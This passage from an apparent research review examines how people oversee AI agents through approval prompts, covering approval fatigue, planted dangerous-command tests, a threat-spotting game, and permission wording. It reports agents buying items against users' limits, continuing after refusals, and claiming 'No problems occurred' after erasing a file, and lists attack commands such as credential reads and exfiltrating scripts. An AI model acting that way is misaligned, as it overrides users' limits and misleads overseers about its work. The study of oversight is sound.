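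More detailed instructions improved compliance but did not guarantee it. The researchers wrote each participant's preferences into a short list of conditions, such as confirming first when an item is not returnable, and added it to the model's instructions. With the list, all 16 models made fewer purchases that the participant would not have allowed. In cases where the participant wanted the model to stop or ask, Gemini 3.1 Pro went ahead 42% of the time without the list and 11% with it. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the rate fell from 87% to 48%. A user who wrote out the same conditions might reasonably feel protected, but their actual risk would still vary widely by model.

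### Whether users believe their limits will hold

The inbox deletion and the agent tests show that limits set in words can fail, but not how many users believe such limits are binding, or how much safer an action seems after someone sets one. Zhang and colleagues used a simulated user, and Shimizu and colleagues asked people what they would permit, not whether they expected an agent to comply.

People in these incidents seem to have mixed some trust with caution. Yue relied on an instruction to protect her real inbox, but only after weeks of testing and an attempt to remove conflicting instructions. Robb had friends test his instruction to Muse after the keyboard sale had gone wrong, so his caution is little evidence of what people expect before anything has happened.

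Shimizu and colleagues also cite a survey of 25,590 people, in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself. Many people evidently want the final say, but the survey doesn't show whether they think telling an agent to "ask first" is enough to secure it.

An experiment could measure more directly whether people treat an instruction to an agent as equivalent to an enforced rule. Researchers could tell some participants that a user has asked an agent in chat to wait for approval, and tell others that the user has switched on a setting that requires approval. Both groups would estimate how likely the agent is to delete something without permission. Similar estimates would suggest that they do treat the two as equivalent. Comparing these estimates with those of a third group, told of no limit, would show how much the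 instruction reduced perceived risk. Researchers could also ask participants how closely they would supervise the agent, because a limit that makes people stop watching could leave them worse off than no limit.

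## How do people answer approval prompts from AI agents?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before starting a task. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to carry out a particular action. Both figures come from ordinary use, where mistakes can have real consequences.

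### Standing rules and approval fatigue

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets it run some Bash commands without asking. Bash is a language for giving commands to an operating system. Such a rule can be as narrow as allowing a single code formatter, but 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which runs whatever code it receives. Anthropic considers these last two kinds of rule essentially equivalent, because an agent that can run any Python script can write one that deletes files. The share of users with a Bash rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

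Sixty-two percent of users had either switched on a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a Bash prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. Some of these users surely accepted the risk knowingly. Others may have only wanted to stop one question about a Python script and not realised how much else they were allowing.

The 97% approval rate counts only the prompts people still see. Standing rules remove some prompts from the count, as Firefox's saved exceptions did, and people who skip all checks aren't counted, so the rate would probably be higher if everyone saw every prompt.

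Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from repeatedly answering an agent's prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", and gives an earlier approval rate of 93%. The rise from 93% to 97% means the rejection rate fell by more than half. Fatigue could explain this, but newer models may also have proposed fewer commands that deserved rejection.

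Experienced users let agents act without approval more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which summarises an Anthropic study of usage, reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* interprets this as a shift from checking each step to interrupting when the work goes wrong. Interrupting can work when a program is heading in the wrong direction, but it can't undo a command that has already sent a password to a stranger.

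### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

To find out whether people notice danger in a prompt, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

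Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused when asked to approve dangerous commands. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The post doesn't give the rate at which testers refused harmless commands, so their sensitivity (d') is unknown. If they refused 3% of them, a rough guess based on how often ordinary users reject requests, their d' would be 0.78, meaning they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, but poorly. Their c would be 1.49, a strong leaning towards approval.

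The decline during a session is also hard to interpret without the missing figure, the rate at which testers refused harmless commands. If that rate stayed at 3%, their d' fell from about 0.93 to 0.24, which means they had almost stopped distinguishing dangerous commands from routine ones. One would expect this of people who no longer read the prompts. If the rate fell to 0.5%, their d' stayed at about 0.93 and they had only become readier to approve everything. That would fit people who still read the prompts but had come to expect the commands to be safe.

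Part of the decline may also come from differences between testers. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner than someone who studies each one, so the late group could contain more careless people. Unless the vendor randomly assigned the position of the dangerous command, the comparison does not show how much each person's attention fell.

Anthropic published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It promotes auto mode as a way to get more work done, so it benefits if people conclude that their own approvals protect them very little. The post also doesn't list the dangerous commands, so it is hard to judge how obvious they were. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) readily accepts that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not stay careful. He asks for more independent confirmation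 of Anthropic's security claims, though he mainly doubts how well auto mode resists attacks.

### What an approval rate can show

Even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. The table compares four reviewers on 10,000 hypothetical prompts, 100 of them for harmful commands. The first reviewer rejects harmful commands at the rate Anthropic's testers did and harmless ones at the rate ordinary users reject requests. The first rate comes from a laboratory and the second from the field, and the share of harmful prompts is invented, so the numbers are only illustrative.

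| Reviewer | Harmful requests approved (of 100) | Harmless requests denied (of 9,900) | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies 13.6% of harmful and 3% of harmless requests | 86 | 297 | 96.9% |
| Denies 90% of harmful and 2% of harmless requests | 10 | 198 | 97.1% |
| Denies 3% of all requests at random | 97 | 297 | 97.0% |
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |

The second reviewer catches most of the dangerous actions but has almost the same approval rate as the third, who reads nothing. The perfect reviewer approves the most. Anthropic's 97% approval rate is therefore compatible with careful reading. The experiment with the planted command is much stronger evidence that people are not reading carefully.

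A high approval rate doesn't show that people think the actions are safe. A user might understand that a bad command could wipe a disk and still decide that reading every prompt isn't worth the time, especially with a recent backup. If reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds, reading 10,000 would take about 28 hours. That is about 17 minutes for each harmful request found if 100 of the prompts are harmful, or the full 28 hours if only one is.

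### What practitioners say they do

People describe themselves as more careful than the experiment suggests they are. Salerno and colleagues asked survey respondents how they handle permission requests and let them choose more than one answer. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some said they look for particular details, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

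Respondents said their attention depends on the request. Most check more carefully when a request would let the agent write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%), or when it is unexpected (63.6%). About a third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, read nothing and tested the result afterwards.

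The table shows which permissions respondents said they treat differently from others.

| More likely to grant | Less likely to grant | Would never grant |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access (98.1%) | Deleting files (69.2%) | Access to sensitive data (61.7%) |
| Actions in an isolated environment (82.2%) | Requests that don't fit the task (67.3%) | Access to email or other personal information (58.9%) |
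| Access with clear limits (81.3%) | | Full control of the system (56.1%) |
| | | Deletion (23.4%) |

These answers suggest that practitioners do perceive risk and consider severity, reversibility and purpose. But two of their rules conflict. Nearly everyone is more comfortable with read-only access, and most would never let an agent see sensitive data. A command that displays a file of passwords is read-only, so someone reassured by that could approve access they say they would always refuse.

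Worry does not reliably make people check more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, yet 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

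Developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions in this way (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy use could otherwise have explained it, since people who use agents a lot may both hear of more problems and have more prompts to answer. Perhaps developers don't think of problems that happened to other people when they see a familiar prompt.

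Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were about as likely as other developers to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%). Reviewing code is an established part of a programmer's work, and colleagues may notice if it is done badly. But nobody sees whether a developer read a prompt before pressing Enter, and the approved action may leave no trace in the finished code.

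Both surveys depend on people knowing how carefully they read. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that participants may not remember accurately, but they may also not have noticed when they stopped reading carefully. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes preliminary research with 12 people who could explain how their oversight of AI had lapsed but often had not been aware of it at the time. If this is common, someone can sincerely report reading requests carefully and still miss the planted command. The surveys are therefore better evidence of what people consider dangerous than of how often they look for it.

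### A game with many more threats

A browser game recorded actual decisions under conditions almost opposite to those of Anthropic's experiment. Players act as the supervisor of a coding agent and approve or deny its commands under time pressure. They know that some commands are threats, and a wrong answer can freeze the game for a few seconds. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 plays. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one threat in three.

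| Type of threat | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | `rm -rf /`, an instruction to delete everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Adding a malicious scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Installing a package whose name imitates a trusted one | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which displays the keys to a cloud account | 35.0% |

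Players seem to have reacted to how commands looked. They caught most of the obviously destructive ones, but they also blocked `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes files the project can regenerate. Programmers tend to distrust `rm -rf`, and someone who denies every command containing it will block harmless deletions along with destructive ones. They don't distrust `cat` in the same way because it only displays a file, which may be why players missed the theft of credentials so often.

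Players most often missed the threat in `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name `analyze`. In the game, that script ran an ordinary analysis tool and also sent data to an outside server. The log just above the prompt showed the full script, so a player who read it could have seen the danger. Players missed the game's three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run outside code.

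About 35% of players caught every threat, but some of them did it by blocking almost everything. Only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands, and 7% approved every prompt. In a real project, blocking a safe command makes the agent stop working or try something else, which the game could only imitate with points.

Some of the answers scored as correct in the game are debatable. Players approved a command to display the settings file `~/.zshrc` 45.9% of the time, which counts as a miss because many developers keep passwords there. Developers who don't could reasonably call the command harmless. A prompt can show the exact command without showing what the file contains, so even a careful reader may have to guess whether it is safe.

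### Why so many people approve

Approval fatigue can account for only a small part of the testers' poor results, even though they refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. They already approved about 83% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on. If their attention had not fallen after that, the overall refusal rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%. Fatigue could explain more if the testers arrived with a habit of approving prompts from their own work, but the experiment can't test this because it had no group without that history.

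The game offers only weak evidence of fatigue. Players improved over the first few commands, then missed more threats towards the end. But a typical play had only about ten decisions, and time was running out, so Wauters suggests that players may have been rushing to fit in a few more commands.

A second explanation is that people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have found the same pattern in searches of X-rays and luggage scans, and professionals are prone to it too.

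This would help explain why the game's players, who met a threat in every third command, caught so many more than the testers, who met one in a whole session. Yan also used a high share of bad requests. Of the 18 actions, 7 went beyond the task, and participants who answered a plain-language prompt for every action approved 40.3% of these excessive actions. But rarity is unlikely to be the whole reason, because it raised misses by 23 percentage points in the picture searches, while the gap between the players and the testers is over 50 points. Players also knew that the purpose of the game was to catch threats.

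When people search for a target, its rarity mainly changes their bias, not their sensitivity. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that people demand more evidence before they report a rare target, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. In several experiments, the effect appeared only when people learned whether each answer had been right. An agent's users seldom learn whether an approval was right, but they may take the absence of visible trouble as a sign that it was. After several hundred such commands, approving seems to have always worked, even if one command copied a password without the user noticing.

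Some people approve commands because they can't tell what the commands do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about how agents handled files and finds that approval prompts show commands but not their effects on files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the reports. In another 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

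Anthropic originally relied on Claude Code's users being developers, who can read Bash and know what `rm -rf` does. It does not expect users of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, to judge a command that finds and deletes `.tmp` files. The testers were doing coding work, so most could presumably read simple commands. Players of the game caught the destructive commands 88% of the time. If the commands that Anthropic calls "clearly dangerous" resembled those, then most of the testers failed to notice something they would have understood. A lack of knowledge also wouldn't explain why testers did worse later in a session, since they would still have been able to read Bash after 50 prompts.

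As in the laboratory studies of browser warnings, the testers may have approved dangerous commands because nothing of theirs was at risk and they wanted to finish. In Salerno's survey, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. The study would have counted a tester as failing even if they recognised the command as destructive and approved it because it could only damage a practice project. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

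Some evidence suggests that people approve harmful actions in real projects, not only in test environments. Anthropic used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among the flagged sessions that used manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that did harm comparable to deleting data from a working company database. Flagged sessions are not typical, so this is not the rate for ordinary use.

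Trust in the agent is harder to separate from the other explanations. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97% of 303 participants said they trusted AI agents, and only 8.6% noticed when a compromised agent deceived them. Of Salerno's respondents, 57.0% are more willing to grant permission to a tool or company they trust. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. But trust usually comes from long experience, which also brings hundreds of prompts and very few disasters. A year of approving commands may therefore lead a user to trust the agent, expect no danger and stop reading the prompts.

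These explanations imply different perceptions of risk. A person who has stopped reading the prompts doesn't judge the particular action. A person who expects danger to be rare, or trusts the agent, thinks harm is unlikely, and a tester in a practice project may think harm wouldn't matter. Someone who can't read the command may feel uneasy but approve it anyway because the work can't continue otherwise.

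### Rejecting plans but approving commands

The difference in how people answer plans and commands shows that they don't agree to everything an agent proposes. But people can reject a plan because they don't like it. A user will reject a plan to rebuild a website with the wrong tools, for example, even though it endangers nothing. The difference therefore doesn't show that plans seem riskier, or that people recognise danger better when an agent describes its work in sentences.

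Other evidence suggests that developers intervene mostly to keep the agent on task. When Wu and colleagues asked why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The difference may simply reflect that risky commands are rarer. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code during 3.5% to 5.2% of its turns but corrected it after about 46%, when they could see what it had done.

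Users also have better reasons to respond to plans than to individual commands. An agent may present one plan for a task that later produces dozens of prompts, so reviewing plans is less likely to become routine. A plan concerns the goal, which the user knows better than the agent does, whereas a command concerns a technical step that the user may have delegated to avoid thinking about it. Rejecting a plan leads to a better one, but an agent whose command is rejected may only try another way to do the same thing. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which then carried on without asking, and he or she could not tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

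The people who review plans may also differ from those who answer prompts to approve commands. Someone who asks for a plan first has already chosen to be involved and probably expects to revise it. Anthropic's figures don't show whether the same users reject plans and approve commands.

Users reject 13 times as many plans as commands, which is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that conversation makes people agreeable regardless of content. A plan is the more conversational of the two, because the agent explains in prose what it plans to do and the user can answer in prose. A command prompt in Claude Code is closer to a system dialog, with a fixed set of choices. The 97% approval rate for commands also shows that people can approve nearly everything without a conversational prompt.

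However, the hypothesis is about how serious an action seems, and a user can argue with an agent at length about a website's design without thinking about deleted files. A conversation about goals might even draw attention away from danger. Suppose the sixth step of a sensible eight-step plan is "remove the old database". A user checking whether the plan will produce the right website may approve that step along with the rest, and later approve the command itself because it was in the plan.

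Researchers could test whether describing an action in sentences helps users see its risk. They could plant the same dangerous action in a plan for some users and in a command prompt for others, then ask those who refused why. The test would also need harmless plans and commands that users might dislike for other reasons. If users rejected plans of every kind more often than commands, but were no better at finding the dangerous ones, the difference would reflect preference. If they rejected more of the dangerous plans specifically, the description would have helped them see the risk.

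## Does describing an action in plain words reveal its danger or hide it?

An approval prompt in plain words can give the reason for an action, describe the action itself, or describe its consequences. For the laptop with the full disk, the reason would be "to free up 3 gigabytes", the action would be "delete leftover temporary files", and the consequences would be "you will permanently lose 214 files, including one you changed this morning". All three can be true of the same `find` command, but only the last is likely to worry anyone. Findings on plain language in permission requests appear to conflict because researchers tested different kinds of sentences.

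### Reasons make people more willing

iPhone developers can add a sentence to a permission request explaining why the app wants access to data such as the user's contacts. Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) showed people screenshots of requests with and without such a reason in *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*. According to Xu's slides of the same title, the 568 participants approved 74% of the requests that gave a reason and 66% of those that did not.

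Tan and colleagues also invented an app called Party Planner and showed each participant one of 14 reasons for its request. Participants' ratings of the reasons varied, but the reason they saw did not significantly affect how often they approved the request. Xu concludes that people usually don't care about the content of a reason or don't understand it. That may be right, but only about 40 or 50 people saw each reason, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

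In *Explanation Beats Context*, Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021) tested both the timing of permission requests and the reasons given for them. They asked 473 people to each use four mock apps with a goal such as holding a conference call. An app requested a permission either as soon as it opened or when the user reached the feature that needed it. Half of the requests came with a reason, such as finding nearby bus stops.

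Participants granted 74% of requests made at the start without a reason, and 92% of those made in context with one. Giving a reason multiplied the odds of granting by 2.73, and asking in context multiplied them by 1.48. Starting from 74%, a reason alone would therefore raise the rate to about 89%, and asking in context alone to about 81%.

Reasons also made people feel better informed, by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale when the request came at the start. But when Elbitar and colleagues asked what the reason had been, only 49% of the answers were at least partly right, and 45% were unrelated to it. The study also found that 37% of participants thought the phone's operating system had written the reason. Someone who makes that mistake may read a developer's argument for granting the request as a neutral description.

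The reasons were plausible given what the apps did, and the effects were similar among participants who remembered at least one reason, so this result doesn't mean that the reasons tricked people. Learning that an app needs a phone's location to find bus stops is a good reason to grant access. But the experiment included no requests that people clearly ought to refuse, so it can't show whether a reason would make people just as willing to grant those. Elbitar and colleagues advise developers to always give a reason. That is good advice if false reasons persuade people less than true ones, which the experiment did not test.

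Reasons seem to have a similar effect on the web. In *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem*, Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues (2025) compared the reasons websites give for permission requests with Chrome's records of how users respond. Users granted more requests when the site gave a reason, whatever its tone. The grant rate was 18% higher with a positive tone and 41% higher with an overlay shown before or beside the prompt, so presentation may matter more than wording. However, sites that explain their requests may also make more reasonable ones.

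The wording of a permission request can affect how well informed people feel and whether they consent. In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) showed 960 people reasons for app permission requests, drawn from a set of 320 wordings. People felt better informed when the reason named a specific function, such as scanning documents. The odds that they granted a request were 29% lower when the app asked politely on its own behalf ("We would like access") than with an impersonal statement that the app needed access. Polite wording had also lowered consent in Böhme and Köpsell's experiment with consent dialogs.

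Some reasons do include consequences, but only those of refusing. CISPA, the German research centre where Elbitar works, notes that users often find a request more helpful when it includes the function they will lose by denying it. An agent could likewise write that it can't finish the cleanup without permission to delete files. The user would still know nothing about what they could lose by granting it.

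### Plainer warnings

A browser warning is meant to discourage people from proceeding, so making it easier to understand should make them more cautious. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested this in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) while redesigning Chrome's certificate warning. The old text said the site had presented "a certificate issued by an entity that is not trusted" by the computer's operating system. The new text said "Attackers might be trying to steal your information" and gave passwords, messages and credit cards as examples. A readability formula put the old text at an eleventh-grade level and the new text between sixth and seventh grade.

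The researchers measured comprehension separately from compliance. In one short survey, they asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose "A hacker might read your email" over an answer about malware, compared with 37.7% with the old text. But there were only two answers, so people who guessed would have been right about half the time.

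The new text did not help people understand which information was at risk. When the warning appeared on a bank's website, only 18% of people correctly said that a hacker might see their bank statements. More than 60% overestimated the danger, thinking that the hacker could also see their friends' photos and the documents on their computer. Both results held whether the warning used plain language or jargon.

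To measure compliance, Felt and colleagues showed different versions of the warning to people using early releases of Chrome. Each version appeared more than 4,000 times.

| Text | Visual design | Share of warnings heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text made almost no difference until the researchers combined it with the new design, which had a bright blue button for leaving the site and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". The new text also made the button for continuing a little larger, which may have cancelled out a small benefit from the wording. The researchers did not try the old text in the new design, so the design might have worked just as well with the jargon.

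The text may have done so little partly because people didn't read it. Felt and colleagues note that users made half of their decisions about Chrome's certificate warnings within 2.1 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read even the new version in full.

A design that gets people to turn back without understanding why probably changes their bias (how readily they turn back) more than their sensitivity (how well they tell real threats from false alarms). The researchers could not check this because they did not know which warnings came from real attacks. Encouraging general caution is reasonable for websites, since leaving one usually does little harm, but an agent is of little use to someone who denies most of its requests.

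### Commands that users can't judge

Plain language has a clearer advantage over raw commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of 290 reports about agents and files, reproduces a prompt that Codex showed after a user asked it to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. The prompt contained a line of code that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement, and searched the file for both words. "Replace 'hello' with 'replaced' in this file" would have been much easier to check against the request.

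The prompt also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, the part of the command that edits a file directly. A user who needed the paraphrase would probably not know that choosing this option could allow edits to other files.

Other commands, like `python3 setup.py`, are easy to read but don't show what they will do. `cargo build` turns code written in Rust into a working program, but if the project depends on a malicious package, the command can also copy the user's private login key. "Build the project" would be an accurate paraphrase but no more informative than the command. The user needs to know which files the command will read or change, and the agent may not have this information either.

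Agents often did not notice the damage, even afterwards. In 68% of the reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In 40% of the cases where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, at least some of the loss was permanent.

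The reports can't show how often raw commands mislead people, because users rarely report a prompt that caused no trouble. They also suggest a limit to what better wording could achieve. Uninformative prompts contributed to some of the cases, but in far more of them, users had let the agent act without asking, so no description would have helped.

### Summaries and false confidence

A longer explanation of what an agent has done may not help people judge it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) review earlier research in which explaining an AI's behaviour often failed to improve people's understanding or decisions. Hossain and colleagues, citing Bansal and colleagues and Vasconcelos and colleagues, say that explanations can increase overreliance unless they make the AI's answer easier to check. In the loan study by He and colleagues,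 for example, people who saw explanations switched more often from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

An explanation that makes an answer sound reasonable encourages people to agree with it, but if the explanation shows where a figure came from, they can find out whether the figure is wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to design the second kind for Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. They ran three studies with 12 people each.

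In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary log, which lists and summarises its actions. One participant ordering food read that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

For the last study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, and linked it to the relevant steps in the log. Each participant judged four of the agent's answers with the new display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong.

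| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new display seems to have helped them catch errors faster, but not catch more of them. With the ordinary log, participants were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases, so they had less reason to go back and check.

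With so few participants, these results are only rough. The increase in confidence about wrong answers was large, but its confidence interval barely excluded zero, and the interval for the time saved included zero.

The check marks may have caused some of the false confidence. They were based on the agent's own reasoning, so an unmet requirement still got a green mark if the agent had wrongly classed it as met. One participant accepted the result because the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense to them. An approval prompt carries a similar risk, because text written by an agent may not match what will run.

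### Stating the consequences

An experiment by Hossain and colleagues provides the best evidence that plain language can reveal danger. They used situations like an agent asking to send `report.csv` to an auditor who should receive only summary totals. "Send the report to the auditor" would be a true paraphrase, and "so that the auditor can check the accounts" would be a plausible reason, but the user would not learn from either that the file contains the full invoice rows.

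Eighty unpaid volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each person used one of four interfaces. The first gave only a short description of the action, and the second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done.

The fourth interface contained the same facts as the third, but highlighted the relevant steps and displayed a summary of their combined effect just above the buttons. For the invoices, the summary read "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and added that sending the attachment would pass it to the auditor. It didn't mention that this broke the user's rule, so the user had to compare the summary with the original instructions, which the interface quoted in full.

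| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Sensitivity (d') | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Details, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Same facts, with linked consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

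The last two columns are calculated from the approval counts for each interface. With the short description, participants denied 45.0% of harmful requests and 8.3% of legitimate ones, so

d' = z(0.450) − z(0.083) ≈ −0.126 − (−1.383) ≈ 1.26

c = −½ [z(0.450) + z(0.083)] ≈ 0.75

When shown the statement of consequences, participants denied 75.8% of harmful requests and 14.2% of legitimate ones, for a sensitivity (d') of 1.77 and a response bias (c) of 0.19. People who saw more information were better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones and leaned less towards approving.

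Most of the improvement came from adding facts rather than from stating the consequences. The statement and the log contained the same facts, so comparing them is the fairest test of the statement. Participants approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the statement and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the statement lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the statement may have made no difference. Participants decided about five seconds faster with the statement, and the interval for that difference narrowly excludes zero.

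The third interface added both the original instructions and the log, so the experiment can't show which helped more. A reminder of what the user had forbidden might have been enough in some cases, but in others, such as the invoices, the user would also need the log to learn where the file came from.

Of the four, the short description is closest to the paraphrase in an ordinary approval prompt. People who saw it answered 57.1% of the comprehension questions correctly, while those who saw the consequences answered 81.7% correctly. But the experiment did not include a raw command with no description, so it doesn't show whether a paraphrase helps people who can't read code.

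The statement didn't help with harmful requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 of these with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how information passed through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

Reading about consequences also takes time. At the median speeds in the experiment, answering 40 prompts would take about 22 minutes with the statement and 11 minutes with the short description. Participants found the fuller interfaces much more demanding. Half the requests were harmful, which gave participants a reason to keep reading, but a user who meets one harmful request in a thousand might soon stop.

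All the statements in the experiment were correct, but in practice some would not be. The researchers separately tested the software meant to supply them, which tracks where each file's contents came from. It identified 107 of 120 harmful steps, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. Hossain and colleagues did not test how people respond to a statement that leaves out the danger. If people react as Magentic-UI's users did to the green check marks, they may approve the action more confidently than if they had seen no statement.

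### Why the kind of sentence matters

The reason given for an action usually describes its benefit. Under the affect heuristic, people who feel good about something tend to judge it both more beneficial and less risky, so a reason could lower perceived risk even if it contains no information about risk. This would explain why reasons raised approvals even though many people could not remember them. It is only an inference, because the permission studies recorded which permissions people granted, not how dangerous they thought granting them was.

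A paraphrase makes an operation easier to understand, which helps when the danger is in the operation itself. "Delete everything in your home folder" is more alarming than `rm -rf ~` to someone who can't read shell commands. But when the danger lies in what a file contains or what a script will do, an accurate paraphrase can still make the action look routine.

Chrome's new warning mentioned that passwords could be stolen, but it hardly changed what people did until the design changed too. The text was easy to skip, and it was the same whether the site was under attack or had merely set up its certificate badly. A sentence that is identical for harmful and harmless cases can make people more cautious in general, but can't help them tell the cases apart. The statement about the invoice rows, by contrast, applied to one particular file and instruction.

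Hossain and colleagues found the same limit in their software. When they stopped it from comparing actions with the user's own instructions, it caught only 30 of the 80 harmful steps that depended on earlier events, down from 69, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. Sending invoice rows to an auditor is often what a user wants, so a prompt can't flag it as harmful without accounting for this user's instruction not to send them.

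## Does being asked for confirmation make people feel safer?

A confirmation step can change how an action feels without changing the outcome. Someone who approves a payment may feel in control simply because they could have stopped it, even if they would not have noticed a wrong amount. Most of the professional testers who approved a planted dangerous command also had a chance to stop it. If confirmation reassures people more than it protects them, it could make them less careful than they would be without it.

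There is some reason to expect that being asked for confirmation reassures people. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) cites earlier research in which people overcame their reluctance to use an imperfect algorithm once they could modify its results. But modifying a result gives a person more control than answering yes or no, and people can be willing to use an algorithm without thinking it safe.

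### Automatic and confirmed actions in the same chat

Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing automation and control*, tested the effect of confirmation on its own. Employed adults in Germany played a fictional employee and used a chatbot to request a business trip from Hamburg to Munich. One version of the chatbot submitted the request as soon as it had enough details. The other first listed the details in the chat and waited for the user to approve them. The abstract mentions 451 participants, but the analysis covers 462, of whom 233 used the automatic version and 229 used the one that asked for confirmation.

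Participants then rated their trust in the chatbot, their autonomy, and the chatbot's transparency, ease of use and usefulness. The autonomy statements, such as "I could control how the tasks were done", come close to measuring how much control people felt they had. One trust statement was that the chatbot would not act in a way that harmed the user.

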